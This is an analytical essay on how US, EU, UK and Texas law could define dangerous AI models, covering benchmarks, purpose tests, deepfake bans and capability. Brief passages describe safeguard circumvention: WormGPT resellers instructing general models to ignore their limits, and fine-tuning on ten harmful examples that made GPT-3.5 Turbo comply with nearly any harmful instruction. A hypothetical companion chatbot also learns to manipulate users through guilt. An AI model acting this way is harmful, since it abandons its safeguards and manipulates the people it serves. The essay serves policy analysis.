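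If a criminal law on AI worked like this, a developer who had tested a model and found that it matched a banned one would know the relevant features, and an honest belief that the release was legal would not be a defense. But a developer who had run no tests could plead ignorance. This would reward companies for not testing their models, although American courts have a partial remedy. In *USA v. Galecki* (2023), the case about XLR-11, the Ninth Circuit approved an instruction that let the jury treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

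### How vague is "substantially similar"?

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. The phrase "substantially similar" is an obvious target for such a challenge. According to Felman and colleagues, the experts for both sides in *Galecki* agreed that chemistry has no objective standard for substantial similarity. The judge told the jurors that the phrase had only its everyday meaning, and they convicted. The government publishes no list of the substances it considers analogues, and one jury's answer doesn't bind the next, so in principle the same powder could be an analogue in one courtroom and not in another.

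Officials have also disagreed among themselves. *US v. Forbes*, a 1992 Colorado case, concerned a chemical called AET. Two years earlier, the head of one of the drug agency's laboratories had written in a memo that there was "a great diversity of opinion" on whether the Act covered it. The judge held that the Act was too vague to apply to AET.

*Forbes* is an exception, since appeals courts have repeatedly upheld the Act, including in *Galecki*. The Second Circuit reasoned that many legal standards cannot be expressed as numbers. In *McFadden* the Supreme Court added that requiring proof of knowledge makes a law less vague. The Second Circuit was less sure, because a jury can convict a seller who knew the drug's features but reasonably believed it was legal, and such a seller has had no warning. Gorsuch, who had similar worries, compared the Act to the sentencing provision that the Supreme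 Court struck down in *Johnson* and wondered whether courts were heading into an "analytical swamp", one substance at a time. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers complained in its *McFadden* brief that the appeals courts were already using several tests of structural similarity.

On this record, an AI law that covered models "substantially similar in capability" to a named one would probably survive a general challenge. Its chances would be better if it imposed only civil fines, because the Supreme Court tolerates more vagueness in laws that don't carry prison terms. But surviving a challenge would do little to help a developer work out before a release whether the law applies.

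### "Match or exceed"

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. High-impact capabilities are judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks.

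Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider in such a decision, including the number of weights, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used for training, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use the model. The list mixes measures of how a model was built, what it can do and how widely it is used, and the Act gives no formula for combining them.

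The performance test in the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 was also a comparison. A model met the test if one could expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a 10^26-operation model from 2024, on benchmarks commonly used for leading models. But the 2024 model used for comparison may not have existed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer.

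Neither law has a structure requirement. Both compare only what models can do or would be expected to be able to do, and "match" and "similar" are no more exact than the wording of the Analogue Act. A comparison does help the regulator in one way, because a developer who protests that rival models can do the same things is close to admitting the match.

### Turning many test scores into one

The AI Act doesn't specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which they wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The method reduces a model's benchmark results to a single number and compares it with a reference model's number.

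The regulator first chooses benchmarks that are general, varied, public and cheap to run, but hard enough to separate the best models. The study proposes six and tries out four on 33 models: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert over half an hour), the hardest level of MATH (a mathematics test), and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

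The regulator then puts the results on a common scale, because a gain of ten points may be easy on one test and very hard on another. For each test, the regulator subtracts the average score from a model's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

Principal component analysis then finds the weights for adding up these rescaled scores. Among all weightings of the same overall size, it picks the one that makes the totals vary most between models. This works well when models that are good at one test tend to be good at the others, because a single total then preserves most of the differences between models. In the trial, the total preserved 69%.

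Here is an example of the calculation with invented scores. Suppose a regulator has tested models A to D and later receives new models E and F.

| Model (invented) | Knowledge | Maths | Finding software flaws | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 12 | 28 | −1.8 |
| B | 58 | 44 | 16 | −0.7 |
| C (reference) | 62 | 36 | 32 | 0.1 |
| D | 74 | 68 | 44 | 2.4 |
| E (new) | 70 | 60 | 30 | 1.2 |
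| F (new) | 50 | 20 | 48 | −0.3 |

Across models A to D, the three scores have averages of 60, 40 and 30 and standard deviations of 10, 20 and 10. Model D's knowledge score becomes (74 − 60) / 10 = 1.4, and its other two scores also happen to be 1.4. The weights from the analysis are 0.63 for knowledge, 0.60 for maths and 0.49 for finding flaws. Model D's total is 0.63 × 1.4 + 0.60 × 1.4 + 0.49 × 1.4, or about 2.4.

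The regulator decides that Model C only just belongs among the most advanced models, which sets the threshold at 0.1. Model E gets 0.63 × 1 + 0.60 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.2, so the rule covers it. Model F gets 0.63 × (−1) + 0.60 × (−1) + 0.49 × 1.8 = −0.3, so the rule does not cover it, even though it is better at finding software flaws than any other model in the table. The flaw-finding test has the lowest weight because its results agree least with those of the other tests. The technique gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the others, regardless of which skill could do the most damage.

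With the real data, the formula in the study came out as

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

where each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the study used as its reference purely for illustration, scored 0.99. To save money, a developer would run the cheap tests first and could stop if the model did badly. A result below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for instance, would settle the matter.

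The ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark hardly changed the order of the models, and neither did recalculating the weights with 20 of the 33 models left out. The four tests had nearly equal weights once they were on a common scale, so a plain average would do almost as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version like this, which a court would probably prefer because a judge can check an average with a calculator.

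The inputs were less reliable. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from bottom because it kept reaching its text limit before answering. It scored 7% on GPQA-diamond, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 25%. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores slightly higher in advanced mathematics than OpenAI's o1-preview, which can't be right. The study describes the exercise as a proof of concept that has known failures and would have to be far more rigorous in real use. But it is worrying that a legal classification could go so wrong without anyone being dishonest.

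A number also makes the boundary exact, but no less arbitrary. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o. About four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put Mistral Large over the line. Still, the developer would know where the line was, unlike the sellers of XLR-11.

### What would count as a model's structure?

American drug law treats a substance as an analogue of a controlled drug only if their chemical structures are similar, partly to exclude harmless substances with similar effects. It's not obvious what the equivalent of chemical structure would be for an AI model.

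One candidate for a model's structure is its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that use its weights. Nearly all leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, but so do many weak ones. Counting a shared transformer architecture as a similar structure would therefore be too broad, like counting every drug that contains carbon as similar to heroin.

Training data is a little more promising. Biden's executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, on the theory that such data leads to a particular kind of skill. But developers of general models train on much the same public text, and the material that makes a model good at hacking may be a small part of it. Most developers also keep their data secret.

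Lineage means that a developer made one model out of another. The final version of SB 1047 used lineage to cover models made by further training a covered model, if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Investigators can prove lineage from company records, and sometimes by comparing the weights. If a model is a modified copy of a dangerous one, that is a good reason to suspect it is dangerous too. But a lineage test would miss an equally dangerous model that a rival built independently, and it would cover a descendant that had lost the dangerous skill.

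A model's weights are its closest equivalent to a molecule, but comparing weights is an unreliable way to tell whether two models behave alike. Models with very different weights can behave identically. If an engineer swaps two units in one layer of a network, together with all their connections, the weights change position but every output stays the same. A large model allows an enormous number of these rearrangements. Training the same design twice from different random starting points also produces different weights, but usually similar skills. Similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour either. A little further training can be enough to make a model that refuses to write attack programs start writing them, even though most of its weights barely change.

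Chemicals with similar structures can also have different effects. Methanol has only one carbon atom and two hydrogens fewer than the alcohol in wine, but it can blind people. Chemists know a lot about which changes to a molecule matter, but researchers can't yet tell which changes to a model's weights matter. Requiring similar structure for AI would therefore exclude models more or less at random, unless "similar structure" meant shared lineage.

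### A model that designs proteins

ESM3 is a model that works with proteins instead of ordinary language. A scientist gives it part of a protein's sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the EU almost certainly doesn't regulate ESM3 as one of the most dangerous models now, but should.

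The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this judgement on the model's documentation and did no experiments to check it. Other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to raise the chance of a real attack. The legal argument doesn't depend on who is right, because the law would not cover ESM3 even if the danger were well established.

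ESM3 falls outside this comparison because the Act compares only general-purpose models with one another. Such a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. ESM3 does many different things with proteins, and the Act's preamble suggests that a model with a billion weights and a lot of training data should qualify. But the criteria in the Commission's guidelines are more than 10^23 operations of training compute *and* an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the first, with about 10^24 operations, but it doesn't produce human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the category.

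The Joint Research Centre method would not help. ESM3 can't process exam questions, so it would presumably get zero on all four tests and a combined score of −5.25, lower than any of the 33 models in the trial. GPT-4o would rank far above it, even though ESM3 is better suited to designing proteins.

Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 by decision, relying on Annex XIII, which mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. It could also drop the language criterion from its guidelines, which are not binding. Or legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment would take longest, but it is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require arguing that a protein model is general-purpose. Drug law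 has less of this difficulty because the Analogue Act covers any substance that resembles a listed drug, whatever its other uses.

### A reference point that rises every year

The standard in Article 3(64) rises as the industry progresses, because the "most advanced" models of 2024 are no longer the most advanced. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this the "moving target problem". When better models appear, an older one can lose its classification even though its risks and uses have not changed. If progress stalls, so many models reach a similar level that it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

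The Joint Research Centre study recommends updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. In its data, nine of the 33 models scored at least as well as GPT-4o, but only two would have met the threshold if the regulator had raised the reference to o1-preview. The study used GPT-4o as its reference as of February 2025, but by July it was suggesting OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic choices.

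Letting old models drop out of the category can make sense if the purpose is to watch for unexpected risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses definitions that separate models whose risks regulators understand from those whose risks they don't, as American law does with new chemicals. A model would leave the category once regulators understood its risks. By then, people may also have adapted, for instance by repairing the software flaws that the model could find. But Article 3(64) removes models because more capable ones exist, whether or not anyone understands the old models' risks or has repaired the flaws they could find.

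SB 1047's similarity clause would have become outdated because it compared models with the best of 2024. A model that matched them would still have been covered in 2034, when it might run on a phone. US export controls had the same problem in the 1990s. They defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second, and the Clinton administration had to keep raising the figure as ordinary computers caught up.

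With a fixed reference, someone also has to work out each year how much compute is enough to match it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that companies could challenge an agency's answer in court unless the statute clearly gave the agency that job. American judges used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

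A fixed reference is better for a ban. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe to release when a stronger model comes out. A moving reference suits duties such as testing and reporting better, because their aim is to keep officials' attention on whatever is new.

### General ability and danger

Models E and F in the invented example illustrate a more basic objection. Comparing models' general ability may not show how dangerous they are relative to each other. A model could be excellent at history, law and algebra and still be of no use to someone planning a burglary.

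Inferring that a model has a dangerous skill from its general skill resembles the inference the court rejected in *Makkar*. Something can share one characteristic with a dangerous thing without sharing another. The inference is stronger for AI than it was for incense because skills tend to rise together, and a regulator could reasonably treat a high general score as grounds for further tests. But the four benchmarks in the trial didn't test hacking or weapons, and even among them, general skill left about a third of the variation unexplained. That is too much to ignore when deciding whether a particular model has a particular skill.

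European law partly recognises this. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Hacker and colleagues argue from this definition that the heavier duties apply only if a model poses such a risk. Otherwise, they say, a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards would count as dangerous. Article 51(1) doesn't state this requirement, so a court might disagree. The Joint Research Centre study doesn't address the question, because its aim is only to measure high-impact capabilities.

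The word "specific" also creates a gap. Hacker and colleagues think it covers only risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in the rest, though they would prefer a broader reading. The narrower reading excludes serious risks that are about the same in all models. For example, ordinary image generators can undress people in photographs, and the EU has dealt with that through a separate ban.

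A regulator could avoid much of this by comparing one dangerous skill at a time. The rule might cover any model that is at least as good as Claude Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks. That would cover Model F but not Model E, and it would include specialised models unless the drafters restricted it to general-purpose ones. Each danger would need its own tests and reference model, and the tests for weapons might have to be secret.

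A law that named a particular model as its reference would also require the regulator to preserve a working copy of it, with the same weights, tools and settings. A drug laboratory can buy a certified sample of a banned substance and compare the suspect powder with it on the same machine. But an AI company can withdraw a model or change the software around it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. The regulator would have to guard the copy too, because the law would define the model as too dangerous to release.

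## Defining the danger by purpose

A purpose-based definition covers a thing because of what someone made, adapted, offered or kept it for. A regulator applying one doesn't have to guard a copy of a dangerous model for comparison. The definition also lets the law treat a hospital and a gang differently when they have identical copies of a security tool, which neither a compute threshold nor a list of harmful effects could do.

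"Purpose", however, can mean the maker's intention, the tool's design, its marketing or the user's aim, and for that tool the four differ. The maker intended to help defenders. The tool is designed to find flaws and write attack programs, which suits an attacker just as well. It is marketed to hospitals for testing their own networks, and the gang wants a ransom. A law against tools "for" attacking computers has to specify which purpose counts, because the evidence for each is different. The maker's intention may be in old emails and the user's in chat logs, while an engineer can examine the design and anyone can read the advertisements.

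The US Supreme Court had to separate these meanings in cases about drug equipment. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court took "designed" to refer to the features the manufacturer gave the item, and "marketed" to refer to how the shop presented it. The shop had displayed its pipes near the magazine *High Times*. In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), the Court interpreted a federal ban on items "primarily intended" for use with drugs. It held that the phrase refers to what customers, rather than the seller, are likely to do with an item.

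### Poisons and germs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined, treats all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes and their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

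Chlorine is a good example because waterworks buy it by the tonne. In 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Those cylinders were chemical weapons, although chlorine isn't on any of the convention's lists.

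The lists set out what states must declare and what inspectors check, but they don't define what is illegal. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, no Novichok was on the lists, and states didn't add any until November 2019. The agent in Salisbury was still a chemical weapon, because it was toxic and the attackers meant to poison someone with it. American prosecutors had no such rule for AM-2201 and had to argue that it resembled a listed drug.

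Even when inspectors can't find out what a government intends, they can measure how much of a chemical it holds, and the quantity helps prove what the chemical is for. Nitrogen mustard is on the convention's strictest list, but doctors have also used it against cancer. A hospital pharmacy might hold a few grams, but nobody could plausibly explain several tonnes as medicine. The convention also caps each state's total holdings of chemicals on that list at one tonne.

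The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses the same idea without any lists. It forbids states from developing or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention has no inspectors either, but UN inspectors went into Iraq for other reasons after the 1991 Gulf War. Their work is probably the best illustration of how to prove such a case. In 1988 alone, Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraqi officials said it was for hospitals. The inspectors reported in April 1995 that the country's hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, and that hospitals buy the medium in small packets, whereas Iraq's had come in large drums. Iraq admitted in July that it had produced biological agents in bulk, and in August that it had put them into weapons.

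A definition this broad can cause problems in criminal cases. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman whose husband had fathered a child with her best friend, spread irritant chemicals on the friend's door handle, car and mailbox, and the friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the chemicals were toxic and her purpose wasn't peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed her conviction. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government's reading would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink, and that Congress would have needed to say much more clearly that it wanted such a broad law. But three of the nine justices thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, and ruled for her on constitutional grounds.

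### A tool for everything

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system partly by its capability to serve a variety of purposes. If an investigator asks what such a system is for, its developer can truthfully say that it is for whatever customers need. The model may also have abilities that nobody designed, so the investigator may find no purpose behind them.

Quantities don't reveal much about purpose either. Growth medium beyond what hospitals can use needs another explanation, but one copy of Model M's weights is enough for any number of school essays or attacks. Training data is a better clue. If a company collected thousands of working attack programs and trained a model on them, investigators could reasonably ask why, though a company that builds defensive tools might do the same.

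The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) addressed this problem for ordinary hacking software. According to its official explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but decided this would be so hard to prove that prosecutors could hardly ever use the law. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use. The Convention covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes, and requires an intention that someone use the program for that. It excludes authorised security testing. Under this wording, the maker of the security tool would be safe if it was honest about its customers, and so would the hospital. The gang would be guilty of the break-in, and possibly of possessing the tool, because it meant to use it for crime.

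Purpose is much easier to prove against a reseller. In 2023 someone advertised a chatbot called WormGPT on hacking forums as a tool for criminals. Two years later the security company Cato Networks examined newer products with that name and found that they ran on general models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with instructions to ignore the usual limits. The advertisements would be strong evidence of the sellers' purpose, but not of xAI's or Mistral's, even though those companies' models supplied the ability.

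### The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes

The two prohibitions that have applied under Article 5 of the AI Act since 2 December 2026 were written with general-purpose tools in mind. One concerns realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a supplier can break either ban in two ways and a user in one.

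One test for a supplier is the system's intended purpose, which the AI Act already defined as the use the supplier intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. An authority therefore has little need to establish what anyone privately thought. If an app's advertisement offers to undress a colleague in a photograph, the advertisement provides most of the evidence needed to prove that purpose.

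Suppliers could respond by changing the advertisement, much as sellers of synthetic cannabis relied on the wording of their packets. The maker of an undressing app could call it a fashion tool. The second way of breaking the ban doesn't depend on what the supplier calls its product. The authority has to show that

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable outcome;
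- the outcome is reproducible;
- it doesn't require significant technical modification; and
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that people observe or report.

*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, points out that this second test is the one that matters for general-purpose image, video and audio tools.

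The text doesn't give a number for "reproducible". A result that appears every time clearly qualifies and a single freak image probably doesn't, but a success rate of one in a thousand is harder to classify. A user who made a thousand independent attempts at that rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and software can make a thousand attempts quickly. "Significant technical modification" is also undefined, which matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can alter them.

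Most disputes will probably be about the safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's regulation gives examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Since restricting use is only one of several safeguards, William Fry thinks a supplier would struggle to defend itself with contract terms alone.

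How well the safeguards have to work is less clear. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose people try ten million times a year to get such images from a photo editor, and its filters stop 99.99% of the attempts. A thousand images still get through. That might be a sufficient reduction, but the people in those images would be unlikely to call it reliable prevention. European courts use preambles to interpret a law but won't let a preamble contradict an article, so the supplier can't safely rely on the preamble's weaker wording. The state of the art also improves, so safeguards that were adequate in December may not be by the following summer.

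### What a user has to have done

The Act calls organisations and professionals who use an AI system "deployers". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system *for the purpose* of producing the forbidden material. The European Union's preamble says that this includes getting round a lawful system's safeguards, but excludes accidents and innocent use of a system that its supplier should have protected better. To establish purpose, an authority would look for requests, uploaded photographs and saved results. The text is less clear about a studio that honestly relied on a forged consent form, because the studio wanted to make an intimate image but not without consent.

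The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image of his neighbour from a photograph, for personal use, is therefore not a deployer. This ban doesn't cover him, though other laws, including national criminal law, may punish him. That is a large gap if the ban is meant to stop people making the images, but a small one if its main aim is to get the tools off the market.

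Testers have a related problem, because checking whether a system produces forbidden images means trying to make it do so. For intimate images of adults, testers can use photographs of people who have consented. Nobody can consent to child sexual abuse material, so that ban has an exception wherever national law recognises a defence for acting with legal authority. The preamble gives testing for compliance with the ban as an example. Companies may still be reluctant to test because the protection depends on national law.

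The European Commission has published draft guidelines on both bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The guidelines may settle some of these questions in practice, but not in law. As the Commission said of its 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions, such documents are non-binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

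### Why the EU went after the tools

Legislators wanted to act before a sexual deepfake is made. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the law, as saying that the EU was now "stopping it at source", whereas victims had previously been left to seek a remedy after finding an image. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that his colleague Sergey Lagodinsky thought the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem, so he decided to go after the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. The same article describes Grok as a main source of such images, and a ban that covered only purpose-built apps would have missed it because it is a general chatbot.

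AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, agreed with this reasoning. Its policy staff Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wrote in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act deal mainly with how the images spread. They wanted a mandatory consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. The final law's preamble calls for a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent in systems meant for making intimate images, but not in every image tool. A universal request would produce useful records, but it would also interrupt everyone who wanted to put a politician in a cartoon, and users could click "yes" without having consent.

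EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, objected mostly to the process used to create the ban. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for regular reviews of the list of prohibited practices, but legislators instead added the ban to a bill about simplifying the Act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls this rushed and the wrong process. In the preamble, legislators say the ban was urgent because these systems had spread so widely since the Act passed. That is a fair reason to move quickly, but the speed seems to be why some terms were left undefined.

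EDRi also criticises the continued export of AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. The Act's bans apply to supplying a system on the EU market and to using it there, so a company in Europe could build an undressing app and sell it only to customers elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since it forbids states from transferring chemical weapons to anyone.

Some critics worry about what victims will have to show. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital-rights advocate, argues that requiring the person to be identifiable makes protection harder to get, and the researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. The identifiability requirement may be a smaller obstacle in a case against a supplier, because an authority could show that the system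 works on photographs of volunteers. It matters more when a victim complains about a particular image.

### "Objective or effect"

The AI Act's older ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, covers effect as well as purpose. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados (2025), in a chart of the Commission's guidelines, lists injuries, deaths and the destruction of property as examples of such harm.

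The words "or the effect" matter for learned systems. For example, a developer might train a companion chatbot to keep conversations going. The chatbot might learn that users stay longer if it makes them feel guilty about leaving, and some users might stop seeing their friends and become seriously ill. Even if the developer never had manipulation as an objective, an authority could try to prove the effect, for instance by comparing these users with users of a version that didn't use guilt. The defence would then argue that the word "purposefully" requires a human plan. The preamble doesn't resolve this, because it says only that nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. The Court of Justice hasn't decided the question, but the better reading is probably that a technique can be manipulative because of how it works on people, since otherwise "or the effect" would add very little.

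### "Made or adapted"

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government put before Parliament in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence was five years.

British lawyers know these words from a 1953 law that makes it a crime to carry an offensive weapon in public without a good excuse. An object counts as an offensive weapon if someone made or adapted it for causing injury, or if the person carrying it intends to use it that way. A knuckleduster is made for causing injury, and a deliberately broken bottle is adapted for it. A kitchen knife counts only if the carrier intends to injure someone with it. The image-generator offence uses only the first two categories, so it doesn't cover a person who has an ordinary image model and means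 to misuse it. The long-standing crimes of making and possessing the images still apply.

"Adapted" has limits too. Firearms law banned weapons "designed or adapted" for discharging a noxious liquid. In *R v Formosa* (1990), the Court of Appeal held that a washing-up liquid bottle full of hydrochloric acid wasn't such a weapon, because filling the bottle had not altered it. By the same reasoning, further training on attack programs would adapt Model M for hacking, but typing a request into it wouldn't. A scaffold built around unchanged weights would be harder to classify. A court might well treat the whole system as adapted.

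In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images and whether the safeguards against this work. Without the exception, a tester who got a model to produce such an image would commit a crime by creating it. The British proposal specifies who may test, whereas the EU relies on whatever defences exist in national law.

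### "Sole intent"

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has the narrowest tests. It forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also forbids developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The guilt-inducing chatbot would almost certainly be lawful under that wording, even if it hurt many people. Under the act, an unequal effect alone does not prove an intent to discriminate.

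The three laws would treat suppliers of image generators quite differently. (The British offence concerns only child abuse images.)

| What the supplier offers | EU ban | UK offence | Texas act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generator made for forbidden images | Covered | Covered | Covered if that was the only aim |
| A general photo editor with poor safeguards | Covered if the images are foreseeable and reproducible | Not covered unless someone adapted it for them | Not covered |
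| A general photo editor with good safeguards | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The word "sole" makes the Texas ban easy to escape, because a developer can add a second, innocent feature to almost any product. A court might disregard an obvious pretence, but the state would have to prove that it was one. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, may demand a high-level description of a system's purpose, intended use, training data and outputs. If the developer truthfully describes even one lawful use in response, it has a defence.

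## When a model counts as having a capability

Whether lawmakers define a dangerous model by its effects or by comparison with other models, someone has to decide what the model can do. The answer usually depends on a condition that the word "can" leaves unstated. For example, it is true that a pianist on a train without a piano can play Chopin, if "can" means that she would play it if there were a piano on board, but it is also true that she can't play it with what is there.

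A claim that Model M can break into a hospital's network hides several conditions. Spelled out, it means that Model M would succeed often enough if somebody gave it suitable instructions, tools and time, and perhaps changed its weights first. As a rule, this becomes:

> Model M has capability X if, under at least one permitted set of conditions, its success rate at X is at least *t*.

Legislators have to decide which tasks make up X, how high *t* is, and which conditions to permit. The regulator and the developer will argue about anything the statute leaves out. If it doesn't mention tools, for example, the regulator will test Model M with the best hacking software available, and the developer will insist that the law covers only the model as customers receive it.

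*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers, too, had no rigorous concept of capability. They inferred capabilities from success at tasks, without distinguishing between absent, partial and robust ones. Some later papers include test conditions in the definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". It also treats words such as "deception" as labels for kinds of output, so a tester can use them without showing that the model intended anything. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability only if its average performance stays well above a baseline even when testers slightly reword the questions.

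*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable. A law with a single threshold has to put everything in between on one side or the other. Suppose Model M gets into a certain kind of hospital server on 2% of its attempts. That isn't reliable, but a gang that can keep trying will probably get in eventually, while a gang that the hospital blocks after one failure has only a 2% chance.

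The choice of tasks matters just as much. A model that has memorised a published attack on an old web server can use it against any hospital that hasn't updated its software, but may fail against an unfamiliar server. *Foundational Challenges* suggests stating the range of inputs over which a model reliably performs. Biden's executive order loosely specified such a range with the phrase "a wide range of potential targets", which one memorised attack would not satisfy.

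### On request, behind safeguards, after training, with help

The easiest case is a model that writes a working attack when someone asks for one. The parties can still argue about how often it works and against what, but they don't have to speculate about what a different model or a more skilled user could do.

Safeguards make the case harder. Some are filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. If a filter caught every attack program that Model M wrote, customers would never receive one, but the model would still be writing them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for instance, are one model with different safeguards. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer trains into the weights. These make a model much less likely to attempt a task, but they usually leave the skill in place. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language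 Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction.

One could say that a model has a skill if some part of its network can carry it out, even if that part is never active. *Foundational Challenges* discusses this definition, using addition as its example. Under this definition, a model that can perform a task but refuses to do so still has the skill. But if no input or easy modification ever made the model use the skill, a regulator would struggle to prove that it was there, and the public would have little reason to care.

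With enough data and money, engineers could teach almost any large model to hack, so a law that counted whatever a model could do after unlimited further training would treat nearly every model as having nearly every capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which testers can bring out with prompts or by steering the model, from absent ones, which the model needs training to acquire. A court couldn't simply adopt this distinction, because a small amount of training may only bring out an ability the model already had, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

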